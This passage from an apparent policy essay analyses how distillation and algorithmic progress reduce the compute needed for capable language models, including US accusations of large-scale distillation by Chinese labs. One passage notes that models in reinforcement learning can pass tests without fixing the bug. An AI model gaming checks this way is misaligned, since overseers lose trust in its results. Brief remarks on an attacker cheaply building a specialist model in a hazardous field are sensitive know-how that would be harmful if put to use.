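The students in the table differ in their starting models as well as in size. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics, while the larger Qwen students started from general models. A general model of 1.5 billion parameters would probably have done worse on AIME.

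DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a stronger model's solutions. Its researchers put the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts at each step. After some five million attempts, it scored 47.0% on AIME, far below the 72.6% of the same-sized model trained on R1's solutions. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. It worked better in a separate trial on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had post-trained. The distilled model of that size scored 55.5%. Distillation gives a small model solutions it would seldom find by itself, so a developer with little compute doesn't have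 to spend it on failed attempts.

### A thousand examples

Much less data can be enough. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google reasoning model write out a solution to each. They discarded every question that either of two Qwen models could answer, then selected 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favoring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, and cost less than $20.

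The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so these scores correspond to 8, 15 and 17 correct answers, compared with the teacher's 18. With so few problems, one or two lucky guesses would change the scores noticeably. DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6%, but it learned from a stronger teacher and 800 times as many examples.

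The choice of examples mattered. Selecting 1,000 examples at random, or taking only the longest or the most varied, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 examples was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000. Correctness mattered surprisingly little, as only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set were right by the researchers' own grading.

A thousand solutions, nearly half of them wrong, probably teach a model to work at length and check itself using mathematics it learned in pretraining, since they cannot teach it much new mathematics. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such work, reports that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to improve or draw out reasoning, and that ten have worked in extreme settings. The model's earlier training may also have included reasoning of this kind.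 DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not include them on purpose. A small developer that pretrained a weak model from scratch should therefore not expect the same result from the same thousand examples.

Researchers have kept reducing the data needed. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), a student trained on 5,000 selected mathematics examples matched OpenThinker-7B, an open model trained on 89,000, while using 53 times less computation. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on 50,000 examples that beat a baseline trained on 600,000. Its training took 8.8 H100-hours instead of 42, which saved about $90 at October's price of $2.74 an hour. Better selection matters more for reducing the number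 of answers a developer must buy, since the final training was never the obstacle for students this small. But selection does not always reduce that number, because Muennighoff and colleagues had to generate all 59,000 solutions before they could choose among them.

Small training sets can also fail. Allouah and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, a general model with 3 billion parameters, on solutions by three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had about 5,000 training problems for each of two tests.

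| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Solutions from Google's model | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Solutions from Anthropic's model | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Solutions from OpenAI's model | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on the teachers' worked steps greatly raised the student's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. On MATH, which is harder, training on final answers alone brought the student to 11.25%, and the teachers' working added between one and five points. Models of that size can do much better. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on a subset of MATH, though it had a mathematics-specialized base model and 160 times as many examples. On harder material, a small student evidently needs either a lot of examples or a base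 model already trained in the subject, and preferably both.

### The price of the last step

DeepSeek's training set held 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens. By the rule from the first section, one pass of a 32-billion-parameter student over that text takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

DeepSeek made two or three passes, so the total was between 1.7 × 10^21 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, that is 1,150 to 1,720 H100-hours, or $3,100 to $4,700 at October's price. Writing the examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek values at $10,000. A developer who did both jobs would have spent less than $15,000. One who bought the same text from a commercial service at, say, $10 per million tokens would pay $43,000, plus the cost of the wrong answers that had to be discarded.

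Far more compute went into the models behind the student than into the distillation. Alibaba has said that it trained the Qwen2.5 models, from which this student came, on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, between 1,400 and 2,100 times the compute of the distillation. At October's price it would cost $6.6 million, which is more than a small developer has. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The distillation, which is the step the small developer pays for, is thus 0.02–0.03% of all the training compute behind the student, and that small share matters a good deal for any law based on training compute.

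Even the teacher's special skill was fairly cheap to train. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's post-training at $294,000, including producing the examples. A small developer could afford that, but would first need a base model like DeepSeek's, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Distillation is a poor substitute for a pretrained base model. The 4.3 billion tokens of R1's solutions would be far too few to teach language to a 32-billion-parameter model starting from random parameters, which needs 640 billion by the Chinchilla rule of thumb. A developer could instead use a teacher throughout pretraining, as Huang and colleagues did on a small scale. They trained students of 0.4 billion parameters from scratch on 1.32 billion tokens of web text. Half of the training penalty came from the real next token and half from the teacher's probabilities. The student's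 loss, measured in bits per byte, was 0.896 without a teacher and 0.871 with the best teachers.

That is an improvement of 2.8%. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, getting the same improvement from longer or larger training would take roughly 1.8 times the compute. But running the teacher over the text also takes compute, at 2 operations per parameter per token. A 1.3-billion-parameter teacher uses 2.6 billion operations per token, while training the student uses only 2.4 billion. The teacher therefore more than doubles the total, and the developer saves no compute unless several students share the stored probabilities. The estimate is rough and the models are tiny, but it suggests that the very large compute savings from distillation come in the last step.

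### Facts take up room

A skill such as checking one's own algebra applies to thousands of problems, but a model has to store each fact separately. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies and measured how much they could recall (*Physics of Language Models*, 2024). A model could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter if each fact appeared a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit if each appeared a hundred times. John Morris and colleagues used random strings, which a model can only memorize, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, 2025).

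At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold at most 375 megabytes of facts, one with 32 billion can hold 8 gigabytes, and R1, with 671 billion, can hold about 168 gigabytes. All of R1's parameters can store facts, even though it uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. R1 can therefore hold about 21 times as many facts as its 32-billion-parameter student, although the two have similar numbers of active parameters.

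DeepSeek's scores fit this explanation. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse than the 32-billion Qwen student on AIME but better on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge of science. The choice of examples also partly explains the weak GPQA scores, since only 10,124 of the 804,745 examples were about science and engineering outside mathematics and code. More science examples would presumably have helped, up to the limit of what the student could store.

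Because of the same limit, distillation saves less compute when the student has to learn many subjects. Epoch AI estimated that distilling from R1 saved several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute for MATH, but only several-fold for GPQA. It guesses that the saving is also several-fold for a model that has to keep its teacher's abilities across many subjects, though the evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models come close to the larger versions in head-to-head votes, where people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini about 56% of the time, but they often do worse on tests of knowledge. The essay's author would be surprised to see a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher with the same breadth of abilities.

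### Students that are too small

Some tasks are hard for a small student even when they need few facts. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) built a teacher from Qwen3-1.7B and a harness, a program that calls a model many times and combines the results. For each competition problem, the harness had the model write dozens of independent solutions, then merge them in groups until one remained. With 85 calls per problem, the teacher answered 43.6% of problems correctly, compared with about 31% for a single attempt.

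They then fine-tuned the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on transcripts of the successful runs, so that it would carry out the whole process by itself in a single response. It stalled near 36%. In tests with a smaller version of the harness, neither more transcripts nor longer training let the student match its teacher. Letting the fine-tuning adjust more of the model's parameters added only 2.2 points. When the researchers used a 4-billion-parameter model as the student instead, it outperformed the teacher.

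The larger model was also better at mathematics to begin with, so its success doesn't prove that the smaller one lacked capacity. Experiments with toy models are cleaner evidence, because the researchers trained every student model from scratch on the same transcripts of a puzzle in which a player pushes a box to a target. Performance improved as student size increased from 100,000 parameters to several million. The largest students overtook their teacher when trained on one search method, while with another the gap fell from 65 percentage points to 13.

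Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose the task is to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a large network. A very simple model can detect whether two points are directly linked, and a harness that runs it on pair after pair will always find a path if there is one. A student that must answer from the whole network at once has only a fixed number of layers to work with. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is right, no such student can solve every case, even if it writes a short chain of reasoning first. Longer reasoning can overcome this limit. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, models trained to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well as the harness, while those trained on short chains did much worse.

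A larger teacher doesn't overcome the limit and can make the student slightly worse. In Huang and colleagues' pretraining experiment, the student did best with teachers of 1.3 and 2.0 billion parameters. With a much better teacher of 3.9 billion, its score worsened from 0.871 to 0.873 (lower is better), a difference small enough to be noise. But the difference disappeared when the researchers fed each token's final internal state into the student's processing of the next token, which added only about 3% to its parameters. How much a student can learn seems to depend on how much computation it does per answer as well as on its size.

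Someone who wants the ability and doesn't mind an inelegant setup can simply keep the harness. Calling a 1.7-billion-parameter model 85 times takes about as much computing as calling a 145-billion-parameter model once for an answer of the same length. This shifts computing from training to use, which may suit an attacker who needs only a few hundred answers.

### Why a narrow field may still fit

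Limited storage prevents a small model from matching a frontier model's breadth, but it hardly constrains a small specialist, because most of a large model's stored knowledge is irrelevant to any one purpose. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character beyond what a good model can predict. A thousand specialist books of a million characters each therefore hold about a billion bits, which would fit into 500 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. A 3-billion-parameter model could store them all and have most of its capacity left for language and general knowledge.

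Filling that capacity is harder than it looks from the calculation. Allen-Zhu and Li found that each fact must appear hundreds of times in training for the model to store it efficiently, so the developer needs either many texts on the same subject or a teacher model that will restate the material in many forms. Good coverage of the field also doesn't guarantee that the model will be skilled in it.

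The best example so far is in mathematics. Gai and colleagues describe QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for writing olympiad-level proofs. Its developers started from a Qwen reasoning model, trained it on proofs by the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math-V2, and finished with reinforcement learning. It scores 40.0% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs, and 56.9% with a harness that uses about 22 times as many tokens. The teacher was about 170 times larger than the student. Epoch AI doubts that a student could keep its teacher's breadth even at a much smaller ratio, but QED-Nano only needs to write proofs.

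Mathematics is a favorable case, though. It requires few facts, a program or a written rubric can check the answers, and commercial models will readily explain it. A developer who wanted a small model to specialize in a hazardous subject would have to learn from stronger models trained to refuse such requests, and would often have no quick way to tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently. The small model's limited capacity to store facts would be a lesser problem, since it could look them up with a search tool.

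## Does distillation explain how laboratories with less compute keep up?

Distillation probably explains part of how laboratories with less compute keep up. Several Chinese companies have built models close to the American frontier with much less computing power, and US officials say the companies did this largely by training on American models' outputs. Nobody has published a measurement of how much those outputs helped. The most careful public estimate is that training on them reduces the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not close it.

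### The accusations

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government is likely aware of this, and they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

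Much of the alleged copying concerned reasoning, software engineering and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Some of it had more ordinary targets, such as legal questions in DeepSeek's case and customer-service dialogue in Alibaba's.

Anthropic has given the most detailed numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these allegations.

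Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the Allen Institute for AI, converted such counts into tokens in his newsletter post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026). He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column below applies that range to each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
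| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering | 290–720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5–3.8 billion |

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China's progress came from its own technological strength, and the ministry urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the outlet's request for comment.

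Some details of the advisory conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list of those models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, so the newer American models could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

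The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. That timing is a good argument against Fable having shaped most of K3's training. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning, since Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model on a thousand examples in only 26 minutes.

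In September, Anthropic made a different accusation, that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that customers who judged those answers would be judging Claude's ability. If the accusation is true, tests of Moonshot's online service could overstate how far the company has caught up. Researchers can avoid this by running the published weights themselves.

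### Reasons to think the effect is large

The fullest case that distillation has a large effect is in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It describes four uses for a stronger model: writing new training data, supplying reasoning traces, cleaning existing data, and grading another model's answers. Each could improve a different stage of training, and the improvements could build on one another. For example, a model that has learned from good solutions can solve more problems in the next stage, which gives it more successes to learn from. Other Chinese companies can then distill from the improved model without querying an American one.

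CNAS also compares the volume of data with known training sets. Lambert estimates the volume for Moonshot and MiniMax together at 150 to 400 billion tokens, while DeepSeek used only 4.3 billion tokens of R1's output to train the six student models described in the previous section. Lambert agrees that so much data could meaningfully improve post-training. But even 400 billion tokens is less than 3% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model.

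CNAS also argues that these are competent companies in a fierce market, and that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" to invest so much in distillation if it were not worthwhile. The investment is weaker evidence of a large benefit than CNAS suggests. At the $10 per million tokens assumed in the previous section, 150 to 400 billion tokens cost $1.5 million to $4 million. A company that spends far more than that on chips would buy the data even for a modest improvement.

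The advisory has the same problem. The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development. They also state that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, but they publish no measurement of how much better the models are than they would have been without the data.

Measuring how much distillation helps is hard, according to CNAS, because it would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the original model and training data nor the distilled examples, and a full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores cannot show how much distillation helps either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to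 distill, or perhaps because the companies spent their limited compute on skills that customers pay for.

### A several-fold saving

Anson Ho tried to quantify the effect in his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI (then better known as Zhipu) combined. Ho asked whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute could make up the difference through efficiency. An efficiency improvement helps the smaller laboratory catch up only if the richer one benefits less from it.

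He thinks inventing better methods fails that test. Finding out which methods work takes many experiments, and the laboratory with more compute can run more of them. It can usually pay more for researchers too. Copying a rival's methods helps somewhat, but the richer laboratory can also copy, especially from companies that publish their models. The copier also needs time to work out the method and then perhaps three months for a new training run, while its rival keeps advancing.

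Training on a stronger model's outputs favors the laboratory that is behind. But Ho tentatively guesses that the several-fold compute saving described in the previous section is less than tenfold for broad ability. If the saving were fourfold, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform like one with 40% of it. The saving can be much larger for a narrow ability.

This is an informed guess, since some of Ho's examples measure savings in training text and others in model size, and neither converts easily into compute. He also points out that a frontier laboratory can keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, which would reduce the benefit to followers.

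DeepSeek's R1 appears to have done better than his estimate allows. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and speculatively guesses 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. R1 matched o1 on several tests but was not necessarily as good at everything else, and DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that the reasoning approach worked. Distillation therefore can't be credited with the whole tenfold difference, even if DeepSeek did train on OpenAI's outputs.

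### Learning from one's own attempts

The main objection to the American account is that imitation only starts the process by which modern models learn to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one. It might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests. In DeepSeek's version, the score that guides training is

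advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward of the group) / spread of rewards in the group

Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Distilled examples help overcome this obstacle. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and succeeds once in a thousand tries. Only about 1.6% of the groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If imitating a stronger model raises the success rate to one in ten, 81% of the groups will contain one. A small amount of distilled data could therefore save a great deal of compute in a subject where the model almost always fails, but much less where it already succeeds fairly often.

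In an August 2026 post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says that distillation is most useful when a model moves into a new field. The developer collects answers from a frontier model and fine-tunes its own model on them to establish the reasoning behavior. After that comes "a ton of work", including generating and filtering more data and extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation's contribution to keep shrinking as developers put more effort into these later stages. He also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because of the dates.

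Beren Millidge argued in June 2026 that the effect of distillation had been oversold. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs. In his view, the big improvements come from reinforcement learning, where developers usually struggle more to build varied practice environments and reliable checkers than to get the first successes.

An environment is a task with everything the model needs to attempt it, such as a software project with a bug and tests that check whether the bug is fixed. The model may find a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and training will then reinforce the trick. The developer has to find and close such loopholes across thousands of tasks, even if it has a stronger model's written answers.

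An imitator also can't avoid the compute that reinforcement learning takes, because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Writing a token takes fewer operations than training on it, but chips work less efficiently when the model writes one token at a time. Lambert says writing the attempts takes most of the compute. If the five million attempts in DeepSeek's trial with a 32-billion-parameter model averaged the same length as R1's solutions, they came to 27 billion tokens, more than six times as many as R1's students learned from.

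CNAS thinks using a stronger model as the grader is valuable for tasks that a simple program cannot check, such as converting a large piece of software to another programming language. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, and that some of the traffic it saw was suited to producing the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that reinforcement learning needs. Lambert replies that the samples were few, that such graders are messy, and that using a model as expensive as Fable for grading would cost too much. He may be right about those campaigns, but stronger and cheaper models would weaken his objection about cost.

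Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a teacher mostly makes a student's existing abilities more reliable. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and the teacher's probabilities guide the training. The students got better at solving problems on a single attempt, but mostly problems they could already solve sometimes. In all 27 groups of results, the trained student solved a smaller share of problems in one attempt than it could solve before training when allowed many attempts. Training barely changed the set of problems it could solve at all. The students included models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the companies are accused of a different method, training on written outputs, so the result may not carry over to a very large model learning from new material.

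Millidge's best evidence that a teacher is unnecessary is a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained from its pretrained base model by reinforcement learning alone. It learned to reason, though less efficiently and with some odd behavior. The test is imperfect because the base model's web text already contained many answers by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained by reinforcement learning alone than when trained on R1's solutions, so a teacher seems to matter more to a developer whose own model is small.

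Millidge also argues that American companies do something similar when they pay human experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but distilling is much cheaper. CNAS, by contrast, takes China's relatively undeveloped market for expert data as a sign of dependence on American models. Both could be right over different periods, since losing access to those models might slow Chinese companies for a while and then push them to develop that market.

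Anthropic, Lambert and Millidge all have some stake in the answer. Anthropic sells Claude and uses the accusations to argue for chip export controls. Lambert and Millidge build models using other models' outputs, so they know the methods well and would lose from strict limits on distillation. Their accounts of how training works are more convincing than any claims about the total effect, because others can check the methods in published research.

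### Borrowed data on top of a large computing budget

The accused companies are short of compute only by comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute for training R1 would cost about $5.6 million, which is twice the most a small developer could afford and excludes the earlier experiments. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) reports that the US government has also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If true, Moonshot has still more compute.

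The US agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data, but they don't say how much to add. At $10 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have cost between $15,000 and $38,000. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies, but at ordinary prices it would have needed hundreds of billions of tokens for the data to cost about as much as the chips. The larger omission is the money that American companies spent to develop the models that produced the data.

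So the success of these companies does not show that good data can replace compute. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, since every answer from a commercial model is computed on someone else's chips. A small developer can buy such answers too, but has much less compute of its own. With $3 million, it could train with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a fourfold saving would make that equivalent to 8 × 10^24, still about a twelfth of 10^26. This assumes that it spends the whole budget on training and nothing on buying answers.

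A small developer who wants one narrow ability is in a better position if it can start from a capable open-weight model. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a new flagship model, but Muennighoff and colleagues turned an existing model into a strong mathematical reasoner with 1,000 examples. The developer may not need answers from Claude or GPT. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open models are now good enough to be teachers.

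## How fast is the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falling?

The compute needed for a fixed level of ability is probably falling several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold. In Epoch AI's 2026 essay on software progress, Anson Ho, who worked on two of the main estimates, gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest estimates include models that learned from other models. For small models trained from scratch on web text, the fall was less than twofold a year in two rough comparisons.

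Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached. It combines the effects of better data, better model design and distillation. Researchers estimate it in two ways, and both estimates can be badly wrong.

### Following the cheapest model

The simpler way is to pick a benchmark score and find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. If we plot these models' compute on a log scale against their release dates, the points should lie roughly on a line, and its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

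Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the American AI-safety institute MIRI, estimates how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and fitted a trend line at each of twelve score levels. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his judgment of which lines to trust was almost 60-fold. For the following year he expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

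Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute fell 11-fold between the two models, a rate of more than 45-fold a year.

Most of the lines rest on only a handful of models, though, and a line can be far too steep if its first model was trained inefficiently. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that this pace, taken literally, is 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. It is better evidence that xAI used too much compute than that the whole field improved fivefold in a month. One of Scher's score levels gave a rate of 30,000-fold a year, so his median is more trustworthy than his average.

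Errors in the data also push the result in one direction. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model sets a false record and distorts the trend, while an overestimate usually goes unnoticed because the model sets no record. An early version of Scher's analysis found that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, until he corrected the compute figures for a few models.

### Fitting all the models at once

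The other way is to fit a statistical model to compute, release date and performance together. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and others, 2024) did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It started from a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters and more training text, then assumed that each parameter and token becomes more useful by a constant percentage every year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell a little under threefold a year. The study covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, so it does not measure the current rate.

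Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler formula. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the data and methods. To find k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share data and methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. With k fixed, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the yearly fall in compute was

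exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimated fall depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, while Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also fitted one line to all the models with known compute, which gave about a threefold fall. That figure is probably too low. Newer models use both more compute and better methods, so fitting a single line attributes to compute some of the gains that came from better methods.

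Ho's 2024 study has a different weakness: it assumes that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that companies choose how much to spend after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods use less data, the fit underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. In his simulation of this case, the fit estimated a true improvement of 45% a year as 93%. When the companies with the best methods used the most data, the estimate was 16.5%.

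Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study had this problem. It estimated an exponent of 0.04 for the fall in loss as the amount of text grows, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. If we take these figures at face value, the study overstated the growth rate ninefold, and the compute needed for a fixed level of ability would take more than six years to halve. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two figures could differ for other reasons. The study attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its sample.

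### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (later recalculation) |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, known distilled ones removed | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher for MIRI | Cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

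Policy papers use different estimates of how fast the compute requirement is falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2- to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3- to 60-fold.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to count gains that come from training for the tests. Developers increasingly train their models for the kinds of tests that make up these indices, and older models weren't trained this way. Ho thinks correcting for this should lower the estimates only slightly, because some of what models learn carries over to other tasks. The correction could be larger for dangerous capabilities, because only one of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined, Cybench, tests hacking, and none tests laboratory work.

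The samples also include distilled models, whose compute figures leave out the compute used to train their teachers. Scher includes these models on purpose, since developers who are catching up will use whatever models already exist. That is reasonable for developers with access to a teacher model, but it overstates the saving for those without one. Removing the known distilled models made little difference in Ho and colleagues' analysis, which found a sixfold reduction without them and a fivefold reduction with them. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so the remaining models probably include some distilled ones too.

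Another objection is that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on GPQA and MATH as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, but they had to write far more to do it. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million tokens to complete Scher's index, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. The extra compute matters to a company with millions of users but may not to an attacker with a few tasks.

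Some other measurements favor the lower figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of using open models of a fixed ability on GPQA Diamond fell 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%. The limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. If the compute needed were falling tenfold a year for every skill, the four stable limits should have risen too. The fastest progress may therefore be confined to subjects such as mathematics, where developers can easily generate and check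 training examples.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the progress that all developers share from what each company does better than the rest. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models because they had no data on the compute used in answering. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with scores corrected for guessing. They fitted

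log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of an 80% score is the logarithm of 80/20. The period term represents progress that all developers share, and the developer term represents a company's own methods, data and teacher models. Dividing either term by 0.79 converts it to powers of ten of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last parts of the sample, from early 2023 to late 2024. Since 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, shared progress cut the compute needed about 7.5-fold over that period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

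Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model at the start of their sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. They attribute 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to compute. By their figures, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two models.

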